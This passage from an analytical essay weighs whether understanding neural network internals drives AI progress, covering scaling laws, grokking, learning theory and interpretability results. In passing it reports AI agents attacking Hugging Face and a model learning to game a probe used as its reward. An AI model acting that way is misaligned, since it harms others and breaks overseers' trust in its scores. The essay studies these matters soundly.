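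Outside language, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, accurately forecast how well agents would play two video games when trained with up to 100 times more computation. The raw game score was too erratic to forecast, so they used an Elo rating, which reflects how often one player beats another. Forecasting this rating can show that the next agent will be better, but not what it will have learned to do. Zheng and colleagues doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

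Models can also improve by doing more work on each question. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the gains from repeated attempts on programming problems, for larger models and more attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points. Extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. Less is known about how much a model gains from one longer chain of reasoning, though Khatri and colleagues' forecasts still worked when they let the model write up to 32,768 tokens.

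### How far ahead a curve can see

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious formula so far. It combines model size, data, training steps, inference steps and hyperparameters, and allows the curve to bend where progress speeds up, slows down or reverses. It extrapolated better than the alternatives in the paper on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks.

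They also tested it on a task known for a sudden jump in performance. A network is given 40 bits and has to classify whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even, without being told which four matter. For hundreds of training steps it makes no visible progress, and then it learns. The formula predicted the jump correctly, but only when it was fitted to some data from close enough to the bend in the curve. A simulation with no random noise had the same limit, so averaging over more runs would not remove it.

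This limit affects the four positions differently. People who expect scaling to produce AGI can point out that developers have repeatedly forecast large gains without understanding representations, which helps explain why investors have been willing to pay for very large training runs. But those who want a theory of intelligence first can fairly reply that fitting a curve does not explain why it has that shape or how long the shape will last.

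Scaling laws are of little use for predicting whether the stall that Kumar and colleagues fear will happen, because these laws predict only error, which does not distinguish their two skull networks. If fractured representations do harm mainly where data is scarce, average loss could keep falling as predicted while models got no better at original research. Forecasting performance on new scientific problems would be a better test than forecasting loss again.

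Predicting the results of training without looking inside the network works least well for safety. Developers can fit a curve to a kind of misbehaviour if they have thought of it, can measure it, and have seen it in smaller models. OpenAI helped to establish scaling laws and predicted GPT-4's programming scores, but its agents' attack on Hugging Face still came as a surprise. Even a perfect forecast of those agents' loss would not have revealed that the attack was coming. Looking inside the agents might not have revealed it either, but it could reveal a tendency that had not yet shown up in any test.

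## What is known about how representations form during training

Researchers can use scaling laws to predict how far a network's error will fall, but not what the network will learn. They can fully explain how representations form only in networks too simple to be useful. They also have detailed accounts of a few small networks that learn a single task, but only partial accounts of large language models.

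### The case that can be solved exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of learning for deep linear networks. These networks have hidden layers, but their units only multiply and add, with no nonlinear step such as ReLU. They can't compute anything that a network without hidden layers couldn't, but they learn in a more complicated way because how fast one layer's weights change depends on the weights in the other layers.

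The analysis divides the data into "modes", each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark, and only the rose has petals. One mode is what all four have in common. The others separate animals from plants, the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose. The strengths of these four modes, which reflect how much of the data each accounts for, are √7, √3, 1 and 1, in that order.

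If the starting weights are small, each mode grows according to

τ × (rate of change of u) = 2u(s − u)

where u is how strongly the network represents the mode so far, s is the mode's strength in the data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. At first u is tiny and grows like savings at compound interest, with a higher interest rate for stronger modes. It levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get halfway is

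t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − u₀) / u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ at 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the network has half learned to separate animals from plants after 215 passes through the data, but needs 345 passes to get as far with the canary and the salmon. The table shows how much of each mode it has learned over time.

| Mode | Strength | 100 passes | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
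| What all four share | 2.65 | 7% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2% | 37% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 1% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

The network learns in stages without being given the categories. It learns coarse distinctions first because more of the properties depend on them. Learning in stages also requires a hidden layer. Without one, the network would learn every mode at the same speed and be halfway through all of them after 69 passes.

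Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that learning in stages produces temporary mistakes. After 300 training passes, the network in this example gives the salmon a score of 0.34 for "can fly", where 0 means no and 1 means yes. By then it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals, but little about how they differ. The score later falls to 0. The paper compares this mistake to children saying that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them.

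Saxe and colleagues' theory of linear networks explains how a representation forms, because it can predict the order and timing of the stages before training begins. But it requires linear units, uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. When they trained a small nonlinear network on similar data, its learning curves were close to the predicted ones, though they warned that the match probably depends on the task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. Theorists have solved several special cases of nonlinear networks, but no single framework covers them.

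Theorists can also solve "lazy" networks, in which training barely changes any single weight. Many tiny changes add up to the right output, but the hidden representations stay close to their random starting state. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate a network with three. When the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved. Whether a network forms new representations as its error falls can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to the task. The μP rules, which let researchers tune a small network and use the same settings on a large one, are designed to keep training out of the lazy regime.

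### The algorithm beneath a sudden jump

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but succeeds on unseen cases only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely what happens inside a network during the delay.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of the training sums right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

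The trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes a × k/113 of a full turn, for some whole number k, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It combines these using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
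4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the results.

One value of k would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from wrong ones. With k at 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

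The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%.

The researchers knew the finished algorithm, so they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They tested how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums with those frequencies removed.

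| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation algorithm grows and gradually takes over from the memorised answers | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Rises to nearly 100% |

The algorithm therefore formed gradually, and most of it was in place before the accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other operations, explains that noise from the memorised answers had been masking the general method. Weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks all the weights, removed those answers because the rotation algorithm can do the job with smaller weights than memorising needs. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data there was no delay.

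This weakens the argument that sudden abilities can't be explained, but it helps less with predicting them. Nanda and colleagues could see the algorithm growing only because they had already done a lot of manual work to find out how the finished network operated. They say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

Researchers have since tried to shorten the delay by building constraints into the network, as in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026). They have also found similar algorithms in other systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image generators trained to add numbers shown as pictures also grok and use trigonometric identities. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Its representations of the numbers began as a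 disordered cloud and ended as a ring. The parts that influenced the answer were scattered through all 48 layers early in training, but by the end the researchers could skip layers 16 to 31 with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Warning signs before the jump

A measure that did not depend on knowing the final algorithm would be more useful. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose one that tracks how evenly a network's activity is spread over the directions available to it:

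H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

Here d is the number of directions in the last hidden layer, and each p is the share of the variation that lies along one of them. With four directions, H is 1 if the variation is spread equally over all four, 0.5 if it is spread equally over two, and 0 if it all lies along one.

In ten training runs on modular arithmetic, H fell below about 0.61 every time, on average 1,020 steps before the network generalised. The fall seems to be part of how the network comes to generalise, not just a sign that it will. When Truong and colleagues interfered with the representations to stop H from falling, the network generalised about 5,000 steps later. In a larger test that also kept the overall size of the weights on its normal course, the delay was about 8,300 steps.

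The measure is still unreliable as a warning. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. In simpler networks without attention, H fell in the same way but the network never generalised. The threshold also changed with the task, to 0.655 for one about rearranging five objects, so a developer with a new task would not know what value to watch for. A formula for predicting the time remaining was off by 4.1% on average, but its 95% range was plus or minus 6,000 steps.

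*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, warns against treating measures of this kind, taken at the moment a network generalises, as descriptions of the finished solution, as many researchers do. It examines effective rank, which is roughly how many directions a network's representation of its inputs uses. The representation keeps compressing for at least 10,000 steps after the network generalises. In small networks without attention, the early measurement of effective rank was three to five times too high.

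Measuring effective rank when networks generalise can also miss differences that appear later. Two networks had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 when they generalised. After much longer training, one was still at about 42 and the other had fallen to about 12. A transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the time it generalised, but only 25% when layer normalisation, a common rescaling step, was added.

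The audit shows that the representation researchers find in a network can depend on when they examine it. It does not refute the entropy warning, which concerns the period before the jump. Truong also cites work in which networks lost their ability to generalise after millions more steps, while still getting every training example right.

### Stages in the shape of the error

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general way to measure what training is doing. It starts from the fact that a neural network's weights can often change in many ways without affecting its error. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much of this freedom there is around a particular setting of the weights. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

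volume of nearby settings that are good enough ≈ constant × (extra error allowed)^λ

λ measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the allowed error falls. If a single weight w has a best value of 0 and the error is w², an allowed error of 0.01 lets w range from −0.1 to 0.1. Reducing the allowed error to 0.0001 cuts that range to a tenth, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the same reduction cuts the range only to about a third, so λ is 1/4. If w has no effect on the error, the range does not shrink and λ is 0. A low λ therefore means that the network's solution is simple, in the precise sense that few weights need exact values.

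The theory predicts stages for a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights and favours those that best fit the data. Such a learner ends up near the solution with the lowest value of

F = n × error + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.5 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has an error of 0.4 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, F is 569 for the simple solution and 745 for the complicated one, so the simple one wins. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 5,092 and 4,461, and the complicated one wins. The learner switches abruptly at about 3,200 examples.

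Developers train networks with gradient descent, which is not Bayesian, so nothing guarantees that the theory applies to real networks. A research programme called developmental interpretability tests whether it does. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a language model with 3 million parameters. At many points in training, they moved the weights randomly near their current values and measured how much the error rose. A small rise indicated many good settings nearby, and so a low λ. They divided training into five stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

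In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it began to use the positions of tokens and learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it built an "induction circuit", which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". One part of the circuit, formed in the third stage, records which token came before each token. The other, formed in the fourth, finds where the current token appeared before and predicts the token that followed it there. The early stages come in much the same order as the ones Branwen described from models' behavior, but here researchers could also watch some of the internal mechanisms form.

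A second transformer, with 50,000 parameters, had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best guess possible without the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of examples it had trained on. Both models went through similar stages in repeated runs.

These results are promising, but λ shows only that something in the model has changed and doesn't identify what changed. Hoogland and colleagues knew to look for the induction circuit because other researchers had described it in 2021 and 2022. If λ changed because a frontier model had developed an unfamiliar structure during training, people would still have to analyze the model's internals to identify it.

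### Whether a general theory is coming

Simon and colleagues argue that such results are the beginnings of a science, which they call "learning mechanics". They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since researchers already know the update rule and can record every weight and activation. They compare the theory they expect to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. As evidence that the theory is emerging, they cite solvable cases like deep linear networks, the simpler behaviour of infinitely wide networks, scaling laws, the success of μP, and the similarities between networks with different designs.

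They acknowledge that nobody can calculate from a dataset how fast error will fall as a model grows, and that researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of a "feature". They also lack an adequate theory of the structure of natural data, which is presumably the source of much of the structure in a network. They expect a theory of deep learning to answer such questions within the next decade, but write that for now "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". This admission, from people who want such a theory, counts against the idea that today's systems needed one.

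Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that theorists have tried for decades without success by arguing that the most interesting phenomena are recent, the field has grown, and other sciences also took decades. They accept that current theories cover systems much simpler than language models, but argue that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, as μP has been. Some critics think AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help. This is their least certain reply, because it depends on how good AI becomes at research.

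Even a successful learning mechanics would not show what a particular model has learned. Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to resolve questions about meaning on its own. They hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

### Wolfram's doubt that there is anything compact to find

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram thinks a general explanation of what trained systems do may not exist. In his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he bases this on "computational irreducibility". A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run every step.

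Wolfram trained systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid in which each cell uses one of two fixed rules to set its colour from its neighbours' colours one step earlier. Training changes one cell's rule at random and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Training reached this goal easily, but different runs found different solutions, and most had no recognisable mechanism. A person could get the same result by changing the rule in one well-chosen place, but training normally missed this solution.

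He concludes that machine learning picks up complicated processes that happen to do what is wanted, rather than building mechanisms. This would be like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones fitted. He also thinks that a system people can understand cannot use the full power of computation.

The rotation algorithm is a good counterexample to the strongest version of this view, because training found a mechanism that can be described in four steps and that people could check. Wolfram's experiments also lacked two things that probably helped the algorithm form. His training had nothing like weight decay to push the system toward simplicity, and his task, surviving for exactly 50 steps, has no underlying rule to discover, whereas addition does. But language is much messier than addition, and a model may need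 many facts and special cases that no short theory could capture.

Wolfram allows that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold, and he mentions the smooth training curves of large models as a possible example. Simon and colleagues are looking for this kind of overall regularity, so they disagree with him less than it might seem. The remaining dispute is whether the regularities will concern anything people care about, such as what a model knows or intends.

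If Wolfram is right, the in-principle reading is very hard to defend. Training would be able to find powerful systems because it is not limited to processes people can explain, and requiring people to understand the systems first would rule out the most capable ones.

### The size of the systems behind these results

According to Simon and colleagues, modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens. Most of what researchers know about how representations form comes from much smaller networks or much simpler tasks.

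| Result | System | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution for learning in stages | Linear network with about 33,000 weights, in the 2013 simulation | Properties of 32 items |
| Rotation algorithm | One-layer transformer with about 230,000 parameters | Addition modulo 113 |
| Falling entropy before the jump | One-layer transformer | Modular arithmetic and rearranging five objects |
| Stages marked by λ | Two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters | Predicting ordinary text |
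| Collapse to a ring | 48-layer transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters | Arithmetic modulo 97 |

Hoogland and colleagues found their stages in a model with about 3 million parameters, whereas a large language model might have 300 billion. Their model also lacked the layers between attention steps where standard transformers do much of their computation. Zhang and colleagues' transformer is closer in size to a modern language model, but the whole task it was trained on fits in a table of 97 rows and 97 columns.

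Some research covers larger language models. *Information Structure in Mappings* tracks how orderly representations become during training in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and Cammarata has proposed an account of how individual neurons grow. Developers train frontier models further with reinforcement learning, and Simon and colleagues list it as an open question whether a solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning could be usefully applied to that kind of training.

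## Whether knowledge of internals has made models more capable

If not knowing what networks learn is holding developers back, discoveries about their internals should lead to better networks, and some have. How much each case supports the practical reading depends on whether the discovery came before the improvement, how large the improvement was, and whether developers would have found the improvement by trial and error anyway.

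### Discoveries that changed designs

One case began with induction circuits, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that these circuits explain much of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text as they process it. These models need less computation than transformers to handle long texts, but they had been worse at language.

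Fu and colleagues designed a test of what the circuit does. A special token appears in a string of random tokens, followed by another token. When the special token appears again at the end, the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. A small transformer scored 100%, while S4D, an existing state space model, scored 36%. Fu and colleagues then designed H3, which can store recent tokens and compare them with later ones, and it also scored 100%. On web text, H3 had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer.

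In this case, the discovery of the induction circuit came before the improvement. The gain was large for state space models, although it only brought them close to the transformer, which already existed. A version of H3 with two ordinary attention layers did slightly better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6, and several companies have since built models that mix state space and attention layers. But trial and error might well have led to the same design. Researchers had been testing whether networks could recall an item from a cue since at least 2014, long before anyone described an induction circuit.

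Registers are a better example. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one with a list of numbers. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that in some large models about 2% of these lists had values roughly ten times as large as the rest. These lists mostly belonged to patches of plain background, and they held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. The models seemed to be using unimportant patches to store and process information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues gave the models a few extra lists to use instead, called registers, which didn't represent any patch, and the unusually large values disappeared from the patches' lists.

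Accuracy on ordinary image classification rose only slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8% in one model. But a method that finds objects from the model's internal representations improved from 35% to 55% on one benchmark. Researchers had already added spare memory tokens to language models, so somebody might have tried them on images anyway, but they would have had little reason to keep them if they had looked only at classification scores. Meta used registers again in its DINOv3 vision models in 2025. That year, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues got much the same benefit in models that were already trained. They redirected the large values to an extra token, which they could hardly have done without first tracing those values to a few neurons.

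Something similar happens in language models. Each attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights must add up to 1, so some tokens receive attention even when none are relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that this attention usually goes to the first few tokens, regardless of their content. This explained why models broke down on long streams of text when developers saved memory by discarding the oldest tokens. A version of Llama 2 that kept only the latest 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.4. Keeping the first tokens let the model run on endless text, but it still could not use information from the tokens it had discarded.

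Two years later, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) largely removed these attention sinks. They multiplied the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1, so that a head's output could be reduced to almost nothing when it wasn't useful. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 47% to 5%, and a model with 15 billion parameters gained about 2 percentage points on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen team then used the design in a released model. But the researchers found the best gate by comparing about 30 variants, and the sinks mainly helped to explain why it worked, so the gain came at least as much from trial and error as from understanding.

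### Rewarding regular representations

Sheppard and colleagues started from a more general observation, that the networks people bred on Picbreeder were much more regular inside than the ones trained to draw the same pictures. They therefore designed a second network that rewards the first for being regular. They call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO. In its basic form, each training step works like this:

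1. The main network processes a batch of examples. The UFO receives the activity of one hidden unit across the batch, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. The UFO squeezes this list down to as few as two numbers and tries to rebuild the list from them.
3. The main network adjusts its weights to reduce a combined error, while the UFO stays fixed.
4. The UFO adjusts its own weights to rebuild the lists better, but it learns only from the values it rebuilt best.

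The combined error is

total error = error on the task + λ × error in rebuilding

where λ sets how much regularity matters. It starts at zero, so that the main network can begin learning the task without interference.

Regular patterns are easier to rebuild because they take fewer numbers to describe. If a unit's activity follows a wave, two numbers can record how fast it oscillates and where it starts, which would not be enough for a hundred unrelated values. The rescaling prevents the main network from gaining an advantage just by making its activity tiny. Activities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do activities a hundred times smaller. The last step is selective because a UFO that learned from everything would get better at rebuilding messy patterns and would then no longer discourage them.

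A UFO can also use a whole layer's activity on one example, or attention weights instead of hidden units. When Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the UFO produced visibly more regular patterns. The results depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

Sheppard and colleagues used division modulo 97 as a test. In this arithmetic 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 more than 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted the steps until it got at least 99% of the other half right, which was their definition of grokking. The table gives the median of eight runs.

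| What the UFO regularises | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no UFO) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Attention, one connection at a time | 8,000 | 11,000 (two runs failed) |
| Attention, one example at a time | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Hidden units, one example at a time | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| Hidden units, one unit at a time | 48,000 (one run failed) | Seven runs failed |

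The fastest version therefore needed about 12 times fewer steps than weight decay alone, and 114 times fewer than the plain network when neither used weight decay.

These are large gains, but the first one depends partly on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO by trial and error but kept weight decay at a single strength, chosen partly because it made the network grok reliably at around 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap. The gains are also measured in steps, not computation, and each step requires more computation because a second network has to run. The fastest version needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which is practical for 9,312 division problems but not for language. The versions that process one example at a time would scale better, though they too would need changes to work on ordinary text.

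The observation of a well-organised network came first, but it may not have been essential. In 2019 Bhalodia and colleagues had already trained a second network to rebuild a hidden layer's activity and used its errors to guide the first. They wanted activity with fewer dimensions and had not started from such an observation. Even a UFO with fixed random weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 in one version, so some of the benefit comes from forcing activity through a bottleneck. Regularising attention worked best, though, and the method of Bhalodia and colleagues did not do that.

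Sheppard and colleagues suggest that making a network more interpretable could sometimes make it more capable, much as students learn a subject better by explaining it to others. In their experiment, however, the explanations went to another network, so nobody had to know what any pattern meant. Sutton could accept this approach, since people supplied only the general idea that good representations are regular and the rest came from training.

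### A probe as a reward

Reducing hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact, depends more directly on what a model represents. Checking such claims takes a lot of resources, because a person or another model has to look each one up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the model's own activations to check them with fewer resources. They work at Goodfire, which sees training as a direct test of its tools. Goodfire argues that if interpretability really shows what a model is learning, it should help developers get the results they want.

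The model was Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's answers as true or false. Prasad and colleagues then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. One probe found factual claims, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and their scores were the main part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

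The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Training the model accounted for only 10 of those 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from corrections in the text, which made the model more careful in the rest of its answer, and the last 13 came from claims the model fixed or withdrew. According to Goodfire's post on *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9% even in the model without the new training. The system also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

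Most standard test scores hardly changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply learned to say less.

Researchers had already discovered that models carry signals about whether their claims are true, and the probes used those signals. When Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible corrections and used the probes to pick the best, they got a good one nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they asked Gemma to grade the corrections, which shows that the model's activations held useful information missing from its written grades.

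Still, developers could have obtained a similar reward without looking inside the model. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini and web search for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,818 for the probes. The probes imitated Gemini's labels, so their main benefit was lower cost, which matters a great deal if developers could not otherwise afford the training. Prasad and colleagues say the mechanisms behind the model's changes remain elusive.

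Using a probe as a reward also carries the risk Amodei warned about, that the model learns only to score well on the probe. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, and the probes still worked after training. In a Stanford student report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could detect almost perfectly whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle, but the model's performance collapsed when they added that probe to the reward.

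### Editing hidden reasoning

Some experimental models reason in activations instead of words. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass six lists of activations forward before they answer. They found that a linear map could approximately convert these lists into the activations the model has when it writes out the same steps. They then used that map and other findings to nudge the activations while the model ran, without retraining it.

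Chang and colleagues report higher accuracy in all 120 of their comparisons, across five methods, three models and four sets of questions. But the gains were only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest took one model from 50.4% to 52.2% on a 1,319-question test of school mathematics, or about 24 more correct answers. Meta reported about 84% on that test for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that writes its reasoning in words. Chang and colleagues' best result with a Llama model of that size was 62.2%.

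The evidence that understanding produced these gains is also weaker than it looks. The paper describes the early activations as critical, yet removing all six lists changed the model's answer only 10.7% of the time. Chang and colleagues chose how strongly to shift the activations by testing settings on a validation set. The accuracies they report for that set are identical to their test results, so the questions may have been the same. One method shifts the activations towards the correct answer, but the paper doesn't clearly explain how it could do that without already having the answer.

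### The practical record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have received much more attention than any of these methods. If they recover the concepts a model uses, they should make many practical tasks easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to use them to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data.

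An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe limited to one of the autoencoder's features could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team had expected the probe with fewer features to do better on the new tricks, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely than a full probe to pick up accidental patterns. Even a full probe did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information.

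The autoencoder did help the team notice accidental differences in formatting between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of problem with simpler methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a good alternative, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win".

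Features that people can label may not be the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two tests, four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features. On real language models, they fixed or restricted part of each autoencoder to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to a model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. A developer could not tell from these scores whether an autoencoder had found the features the model uses.

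Results on steering, where people strengthen a feature to change what a model writes, have improved a little. On an earlier benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled an autoencoder's features using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, the autoencoder came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, but it still did worse than asking the model for the desired topic in a prompt.

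Google DeepMind's team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after these results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says sparse autoencoders are still good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better by building a dataset for it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work on Claude in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

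One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. By that standard, a few years without practical results are little evidence of what interpretability will eventually achieve. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it does little to support the practical reading. Models improved enormously during those years, so their developers evidently did not need working sparse autoencoders to make progress. Most of these tests concerned monitoring and control, and very few tried to make a model more capable.

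### Where past gains came from

Developers have found much larger improvements elsewhere. Estimates in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) imply that better methods reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They removed individual improvements from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

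Much of the remainder came from replacing older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so experiments on small models understate it. The transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all the words in a sentence at once, and they settled many details by comparing variants. Another large gain came from balancing model size against the amount of training data, as in Chinchilla, whose designers fitted curves to the results of hundreds of training runs. Neither group got its idea by working out what a trained network represented.

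Smaller improvements often have even less theory behind them. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several replacements for a standard part of it and found that some worked better. His paper, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, offers no explanation and attributes their success to "divine benevolence". Many large language models now use one of these replacements.

Knowledge of internals has occasionally made models more capable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made pictures of what the units in a leading image network responded to. The pictures showed that the network's first layers were missing some kinds of detail, so Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and moved them in smaller steps. This reduced the error on a major benchmark by 1.7 percentage points. A year later, a team at Oxford achieved a much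 lower error with many layers of even smaller filters, a design it chose by comparing networks of different depths.

This record is good evidence that progress has not depended on interpretability so far. It is weaker evidence that interpretability could not have helped, because very few people worked on it for most of that period. Developers may also have found the easiest improvements first and may need better explanations of how models work to find the rest.

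### When AI does the research

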